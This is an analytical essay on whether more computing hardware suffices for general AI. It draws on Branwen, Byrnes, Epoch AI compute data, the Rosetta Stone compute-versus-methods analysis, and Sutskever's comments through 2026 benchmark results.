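Branwen argues that learning to predict text might be enough to produce general intelligence. A program that has no information about English needs 8 bits to specify each character, equivalent to choosing among 256 equally likely options. Using the frequency of each letter reduces this to about 5 bits, and using vocabulary and grammar reduces it to about 2. People need about 0.7 bits, equivalent to choosing among 1.6 options. To get from 2 bits to 0.7, a model has to predict things like whether ice cream melts or freezes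 in a freezer, or what a character in a story believes. These cases are rare, so each has a tiny effect on the average. Even always guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds less than 0.02 bits per character. But Branwen argues that a model that predicted as well as a person in every case could do any job that consists of writing text.

He thinks large networks should learn such things because training favours general methods over memorising when there are enough examples. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition. With more sums than that, the method takes up less space.

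Branwen himself long found this argument too good to be true. Learning the rare cases might take more text than exists, or an architecture might never learn more than the surface patterns of language, however large it became. A formula fitted to GPT-3 and smaller models predicts that a thousandfold increase in computation reduces the prediction error by only 28%, which he estimated would still leave the model short of human level. He knew of nobody who could say which abilities a given reduction would bring.

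He suspects that the choice of architecture matters mainly for efficiency, and that even recurrent networks, the older family that includes the LSTM, would have worked with enough computation and data. But an architecture can be so inefficient that nobody tries it at the necessary scale. Extrapolating the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted suggests that an LSTM would have needed about 850 times as much computation to match GPT-3. GPT-3 cost around $5 million to train, so the LSTM would have cost over $4 billion. In 2020 nobody would have spent that much on a language model without knowing that it would work.

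Branwen contrasts this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind. In this version, AGI needs many separate algorithms, roughly one for each part of a mammal's brain, and researchers have to invent them one at a time. Large computers matter because they help researchers find these algorithms, which is close to the access claim.

In 2004, Branwen thought that people who expected faster computers to lead to AI were engaged in numerology, since no general algorithm existed that could use the extra power. By 2020 he conceded that they had been right: "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come." In his account, hardware led to general methods because people used it to find them. This supports the claim that hardware matters because it gives people access to experiments at least as well as it supports the claim that enough hardware is sufficient for general intelligence.

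*Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) accepts, for the sake of argument, the optimistic assumption that "scale is all you need" and tries to estimate the scale required and its cost. Its author thinks general intelligence is possible but would take more than better hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) does not accept the assumption. He thinks language models owe nearly all their power to imitating human text, which naturally limits them to what people already know. He therefore doesn't expect any amount of computation to make them superintelligent, though he doesn't argue for this in detail and expects events to settle the matter soon.

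One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that several quite different architectures, including Mamba, now match the transformer but don't substantially exceed it, and concluded that most gains come from scale. Another pointed out that these architectures may share a limitation of the whole approach. Both explanations predict equal performance, so we can't use it to decide between them.

### If the idea comes last

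People worry that with a hardware overhang, many groups could run the missing method as soon as somebody found it. If hardware were barely sufficient when somebody found it, only the owners of the largest computers could run it at first.

If an AGI needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, OpenAI's computing power in 2025 (about 1.7 million H100s at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s each) could run nearly 7 million copies. If the discovery came ten years later and computation per dollar had grown 49% a year, the same money would buy enough hardware to run 54 times as many.

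According to Byrnes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner would probably make the transition slower and more manageable, because the overhang would be smaller. Byrnes thinks this argument comes too late, because the overhang is already enormous. Branwen used the same concept in 2020 to explain why other companies had not built their own GPT-3. They had the computers and the money, so he thought they lacked the belief that scaling would work.

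An overhang also means that more groups can run a method than can discover it. Cheap hardware lets more groups run a method as soon as somebody publishes or steals it. It lets more groups discover the method only if the search itself needs computation that they could not afford before.

### Byrnes's gaming computer

Byrnes gives one of the lowest detailed estimates of the hardware an AGI needs. He thinks there is a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming computer from January 2023 could run one at human speed. He defines AGI as a system that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did, and he allows researchers about three years to make it efficient after the method becomes widely known.

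Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's report, in which about 10¹⁴ synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 signals a second, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second in total. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. Byrnes thinks 1 is enough, because neurons may be doing little more than simple logic. He would then divide the total by perhaps 100, since a programmer who understood the brain's method would not have to imitate its neurons, though he says he is not justifying this factor. After these reductions, he treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, which the RTX 4090 nearly reaches.

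He also cites a 2018 remark by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that beating people at chess takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. Christiano thought it conceivable that an AI no more intelligent than a crow, but designed for science, could outdo human scientists. If so, AI could surpass human scientists with less computing power than a human brain has.

Memory is the weaker part of the estimate. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the card's 16 gigabytes. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which would not fit, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes nevertheless kept his overall probabilities. Jacob Cannell, who read a draft, objected that the brain may need its many synapses to compute efficiently, so compressing their contents would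 increase the computation. He thinks training would take about 1,000 cards, mainly for their memory.

The card's speed is also less useful than it looks. A graphics chip reaches its peak speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, while each neuron in a brain connects to a tiny fraction of the others. A program that followed the brain's wiring closely would spend most of its operations multiplying by zero. Byrnes would answer that nobody should follow the wiring closely, but that answer works only if somebody finds the simpler method he expects to exist.

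When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast from 108 people on the website Metaculus was that an AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first demonstration, about 3,000 times his upper limit. They were forecasting a less capable system than he was, so the real disagreement is larger. Byrnes suspects that many of them assumed no important new methods would appear. He admits that the most likely way for him to be wrong is that researchers miss one of the brain's principles and make up for it with far more hardware.

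In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes extends the claim from running an AGI to training one. He guesses that a single gaming card could train it from scratch, which tens of thousands of groups could then do, and he expects a training run to take a couple of weeks. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, however, a 20-year upbringing comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take 24 years on one RTX 4090. Finishing in two weeks would take over 600 cards. One card could do it in three months only if the brain's method needs about a hundredth of that computation, as he suspects. A company could easily afford several hundred cards, but most individuals could not.

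If Byrnes is right, cheaper chips would do little to speed up the discovery of a method for general intelligence. He thinks progress depends on researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results, and they can already afford the hardware. His estimate would then count against both the claim that enough hardware would produce general intelligence and the claim that wider access to hardware would lead to it, since people already have the computers at home but no one has found the method.

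Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that a brain-like method could be so simple if nobody had found it yet. Byrnes compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. He adds that solutions often look simple only after someone has found them.

Another commenter suggested that nobody has found the method yet because experiments using a human lifetime's worth of computation have only recently become affordable. By the commenter's estimate, that much computation, roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, now costs about $200,000 and should cost around $30,000 in five years. (At the price used above, it would cost about $670,000 today.) A university group that could never have afforded one such run might then be able to try several. The commenter did not think that falling prices and growing research investment alone justified more than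 about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

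## What the growth of computation since 2012 has shown

Between 2012 and 2025, AI developers increased the computation in their largest training runs about a billionfold. This growth is the closest thing there is to a test of whether faster hardware is enough to produce general intelligence, but the test is imperfect because methods and training data changed at the same time.

### From AlexNet to Grok 4

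Epoch AI has estimated the training computation of 428 notable models released since 2010. The table shows seven of them, along with what the same operations would cost today on a chip that rents for $2 an hour and runs at a quarter of its peak speed. Five of the seven are OpenAI's language models. The other two are AlexNet and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Model | Date | Training computation (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet | Price of the same operations today |
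|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | $1 |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 38 | $40 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 4,000 | $4,300 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 660,000 | $700,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 million | $47 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 450 million | $470 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

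The total growth depends on the starting year. Sevilla and colleagues found a ten-billion-fold increase between 2010 and early 2022, which is so large partly because some 2010 systems used less than a hundredth of AlexNet's computation.

Cheaper chips explain little of this growth. At the two rates used earlier, 30% and 49% a year, computation per dollar would have grown by a factor of roughly 30 to 160 between 2012 and 2025. The rest, a factor of at least six million, came mostly from spending more money. With AlexNet's budget, a group could have trained a model about the size of GPT-1 by 2025.

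Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training computation since 2018, which was about 4.2-fold a year. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the remaining quarter. Faster chips usually cost more, so even their share of the growth doesn't come entirely from cheaper computation.

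*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016. Computation grew 4.2-fold a year, so larger budgets account for about 60% of the increase. In Epoch AI's figures for language models since 2020, the share is nearer 80%.

### The trend of 2018 and the slowdown it suggested

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute", as quoted by AI Impacts, reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every 18 months would have increased it only 12-fold. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, used the trend to argue that AGI might plausibly be near.

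Ben Garfinkel drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts (revised in 2019). Garfinkel argued that everyone could already see how capable AI systems were, so if reaching that level had taken more computation than people thought, each unit of computation had achieved less than they thought. In Garfinkel's view, growth that fast also could not last, so unless something major changed, progress would probably slow down fairly soon, and people would be underwhelmed by how far AI had come by then.

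He pointed out that other fields treat such trends as bad news. Drug companies' research spending has grown exponentially while the number of new drugs each year has stayed about the same, and nobody takes this as a sign of an imminent breakthrough in medicine.

Garfinkel considered one way to defend the optimistic reading. Someone could estimate from the brain how much computation general intelligence needs, show that that much would become available before the money ran out, and argue that having it would be nearly sufficient. He thought it very hard to make all three steps convincing at once. He also noted that OpenAI's data described only the best-funded projects. If progress depends on the computer that a typical talented researcher can use, the data imply little about progress. Hanson had raised this issue with Moravec twenty years earlier.

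Garfinkel was right about the computation. According to Epoch AI, training computation has grown by a factor of four to five a year, rather than the nearly elevenfold a year implied by a 3.5-month doubling. If that doubling had continued, the largest run in July 2025 would have taken about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 14,000 times as much as Grok 4, and would have cost around $16 trillion.

Measurement may explain part of that slowdown. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Epoch AI's table now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/250 of the OpenAI estimate that Branwen cites. The newer figure implies that computation doubled only about every six months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. But the growth from AlexNet to Google's 2016 translation system, which used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, still fits a doubling time of 3.5 months, so the very largest runs probably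 did grow unusually fast early on.

Progress itself did not slow down as Garfinkel expected. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the abilities of leading models improved nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This finding is shaky, because the same procedure reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Still, the data contain no sign of the slowdown he forecast in 2018. Garfinkel can fairly reply that something major did change, since from October 2024 every model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

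### Dividing progress between computation and methods

Companies usually increase computation and improve their methods together when they release a new model, so comparing one leading model with the next doesn't show how much each contributed. The *Rosetta Stone* paper, which Ho, Denain and colleagues published in December 2025, offers a way to separate the two effects.

The first step is to put all models on one scale. A single benchmark (a standard set of test questions) is useful only for a year or two, because early models fail nearly everything and later ones get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ depends on the gap between the model's capability $C_m$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D_b$:

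$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and $\alpha_b$ determines how steep it is for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Overlap in the models tested on different benchmarks puts the results on a common scale, so we can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2025 even if no one ran both on the same benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

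The second step is to find out what computation does when the methods stay the same. Meta has released several families of Llama models, each with four sizes in the data, and within a family the training recipe is the same. The slope $k$ of the line

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

then shows how much capability a given increase in training computation $F_m$ buys. The average over three families is 0.168. With $k$ fixed, any remaining difference between models must lie in $b$, the quality of their methods and data.

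Among models at the frontier, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The uncertainty is enormous, because the result depends on which family supplies the slope:

| Family used for the slope | $k$ | Yearly fall in computation needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
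| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues distrust the result from Llama 3.1 but found no good reason to leave it out, so their range runs from 1 to 50. A value of 1 would mean that better methods contributed nothing, and 50 would mean they contributed nearly everything.

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Methods account for about 0.3 of those units, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, so their share of progress could be anything from a fifth to nine tenths. The central estimate leaves 0.25 units for computation, which would require it to grow about 4.5-fold a year. Epoch AI measured growth close to this, which is some evidence that the central estimate is at least plausible.

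Earlier estimates were lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. That rate matches both the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023 and the nine-month halving time that Pilz and colleagues used for image classifiers. The newer figure may be higher because it is based on benchmark scores, which also rise with better post-training, while the earlier language-model estimate was based on how well a model predicts text.

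The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen from $43,000 to $73, which is a rough check at small scale. Repeating the original operations today would cost about $4,300, so cheaper computation accounts for a factor of ten. Better methods, data and programming account for the remaining factor of nearly 60, or a factor of about 1.8 a year. This is well below 6, as expected if many of the gains grow with scale.

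### GPT-5, a better model from a smaller run

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model took roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a GPT-5 that continued this pattern would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 probably took less computation than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier and took 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

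GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. But it seems to have performed at least as well as its size would predict. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models, released within eight months of one another, to estimate what a tenfold increase in scale over GPT-4 should have achieved, and found that GPT-4.5 was on the trend or slightly above it.

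The *Rosetta Stone* scores are consistent with this. Depending on the slope, ten times the computation should add between 0.28 and 0.46 units, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 above GPT-4. Two years of better methods would then account for very little of the gain, which may be why people found GPT-4.5 underwhelming.

GPT-5 then scored 0.56 above GPT-4.5. To get that gain from computation alone, at the average slope, OpenAI would have needed a training run about 28 times as large as GPT-4.5's (16 to 106 times, depending on the family of Llama models). But the score is for GPT-5 at its "high" setting, in which it does more computation for each answer, and this offsets some of the saving in training.

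Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the gain to a change in post-training. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Then researchers learned to train reasoning models, and tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining budget. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance.

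OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the computation for experiments, and enough good post-training data, while competitors were taking its customers. So OpenAI applied the techniques to a smaller model.

GPT-5 is the clearest case on record against a strict reading of the sufficiency claim. OpenAI already had the hardware for a larger training run and had just completed one, but GPT-5 was better because OpenAI knew a different way to train it. Similarly, Grok 4 took more computation than any other model in Epoch AI's table but scored 2.51, level with OpenAI's o3 and below GPT-5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat GPT-4.5 with less than a sixth of the computation.

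The case is much weaker evidence that computation has stopped mattering. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI's research budget had grown, so it probably used more computation to develop GPT-5 overall.

### A new method that uses up computation

The saving was also likely to be temporary, because the new method can use a lot of computation too. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token it predicts, or 100,000 corrections for 100,000 tokens of text. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take 100,000 steps towards a solution and receive one score at the end. Sutskever told Patel that these long attempts take a lot of computation to produce and each teach the model relatively little, so a company "really can spend a lot of compute" on them.

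Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase this kind of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million in the example would become $200 million in eight months, as much as all of GPT-4.5's pretraining. After that, further increases would cost as much as any other kind of scaling. Epoch AI therefore expected growth to return to its earlier trend for a while, and it expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more computation than GPT-4.5.

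Sutskever doubts that "scaling" is the right word for this. He would rather ask whether a company is using its computation in the most productive way. A better way of training can look like either a new method or more scale, which also makes the yearly split between computation and methods less meaningful than its decimals suggest. Reasoning models count as a better method in the *Rosetta Stone* figures, but the improvement consists largely of finding a productive use for more computation.

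### Sutskever's hundredfold increase

In the same November 2025 conversation, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought the field was returning to research, this time with big computers. He said a hundred times more scale would certainly make a difference, but he did not believe that "if you just 100x the scale, everything would be transformed".

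After the press reported that he had declared scaling over, he clarified on X that current methods would keep improving. According to The Decoder (2025), he maintained that "something important" would still be missing.

The *Rosetta Stone* slope implies that a hundredfold increase in computation, if nothing else changed, would add very roughly 0.77 units, or three quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. METR's time horizon would become about 17 times as long by the paper's conversion, or about eight times as long by the model of Whitfill and colleagues. A system that could do two-hour tasks would then manage tasks of two to four working days. Some people would call that a transformation, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

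Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, less than half the rental price in the table above, so a training run a hundred times as large would cost about $50 billion. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, companies will reach that scale about three years after Grok 4. With a constant budget, they would have to wait more than eleven years for chips to become cheap enough. Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer and developers don't use more chips to compensate.

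### The results of 2026

Ten months after Sutskever's remark, AI systems had done extremely well on two tests that had looked very hard.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

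Tier 4 of FrontierMath contains the hardest problems in Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics. The technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% for Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the collection in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems, so the two scores are not from exactly the same test. The corrections cannot plausibly explain most of such a large rise.

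Someone who expects existing methods to be enough can point out that the companies behind these gains were mostly continuing the approach Sutskever said would peter out. They can add that ARC-AGI-3 was meant to measure how well a system handles something new, which is close to the ability he considers missing.

Sutskever can answer that he predicted continued improvement. Both tests have answers that a computer can check, so they suit reinforcement learning better than most human work does. He had also warned that companies choose their training tasks with benchmarks in mind, and compared today's models to a student who wins at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice but is no better at anything else. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* provides weak evidence for this. In September 2026 Astra led Epoch AI's overall index and set a record in mathematics, but it scored lower than Claude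 Fable 5.1 in software engineering. As Sutskever noted, more pretraining tends to improve everything, so uneven scores fit selective training better than scale alone. The evidence is weak because the two companies may simply have used different data.

The companies have not published how much computation went into the closed models of 2026, so nobody outside them can settle this. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then over a year old, as the largest known training run. Astra may have had a much larger run, or it may have improved the way GPT-5 did.

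Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in New Carlisle, which Amazon operates for Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip, it could repeat Grok 4's training in three weeks or complete a run more than four times as large in three months. Epoch AI now also estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but these totals do not show how much went into any one model.

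One comparison from 2026 does hold training constant, because it used the same model, Astra, with two different harnesses. On the same day, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with the other, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Training computation therefore contributed nothing to the difference. The second harness may have used more computation while the model played, but it also had to be designed by someone.

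### The limit set by data

Even with unlimited hardware, developers would still need data to train on. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer who increases computation a hundredfold should use roughly ten times as much text. Chips get cheaper every year, but the supply of human-written text grows slowly. Sutskever called that supply "very clearly finite" and said that pretraining would eventually exhaust it, after which companies would need either a different pretraining recipe or another method.

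Reinforcement learning eases the shortage because a model generates its own attempts, but somebody has to supply the tasks and a way to score them. Epoch AI lists the lack of good tasks and good text among the reasons training runs might not return to their earlier growth.

Developers can convert some computation into data by letting a model read the same text several times, or by having a large model write text for a smaller one. If such methods keep working, enough hardware would do much to solve the data problem, which would strengthen the sufficiency claim. But the methods have limits. Rereading helps less each time, so developers cannot make good use of an ever larger computing budget just by repeating the same text.

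People learn from a tiny fraction of the data that a language model needs, so a better learning method would also ease the data shortage. Sutskever sees one possible obstacle to finding such a method, because neurons may do more computation than most people assume. If so, part of the brain's advantage might come from its hardware, and matching the brain would take more computation than the usual estimates suggest.

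### Where researchers stand

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in an interview with the French magazine Alliancy (2026), published as *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. If he is right, more hardware will only produce better language models. The results of 2026 make his position harder to defend, but the systems that achieved them learn from scored attempts as well as from text, so they differ somewhat from the models that people first criticised as imitators of human writing.

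Sutskever's view is less severe. He expects companies to keep improving their models, and perhaps to earn "stupendous revenue" from them, without building a system that learns as well as a person. He told Patel that such a system might be 5 to 20 years away.

*AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) collects several other opinions. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, describes his company's effort as about half scaling and half new ideas, a sensible split for someone who doesn't know which will matter more. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that "it's hard to know what we need". The article itself argues from what happened after GPT-4 appeared. Some people felt then that something more was necessary, and the field has since added reasoning models and the use of software tools. The article suggests that the field would have missed these advances if everyone had decided in 2023 that they needed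 nothing else.

Amodei is the best-known defender of the view that present methods will be enough. The article quotes him as saying that if one eyeballs the rate at which capabilities are increasing, it looks as though we will get there by 2026 or 2027. He is extrapolating from results that reflect every new method researchers found along the way, so someone can accept his forecast and still think that hardware alone would not have been enough. By September 2026 Astra had nearly saturated both tests by at least one way of counting, but the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was an AGI.

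Sutskever has since gained access to much more computing power. In July 2026 Nvidia announced an investment in SSI and a long-term partnership. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), the partnership gives SSI access to Nvidia's new generation of hardware. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that the deal should increase SSI's training capacity tenfold, and that Nvidia agreed to it only after a rare look at SSI's secret research. Sutskever said he now had research worth scaling up. SSI has published none of it, so outsiders can't tell whether he has found the missing idea or has only reached the stage where testing it requires a large computer.
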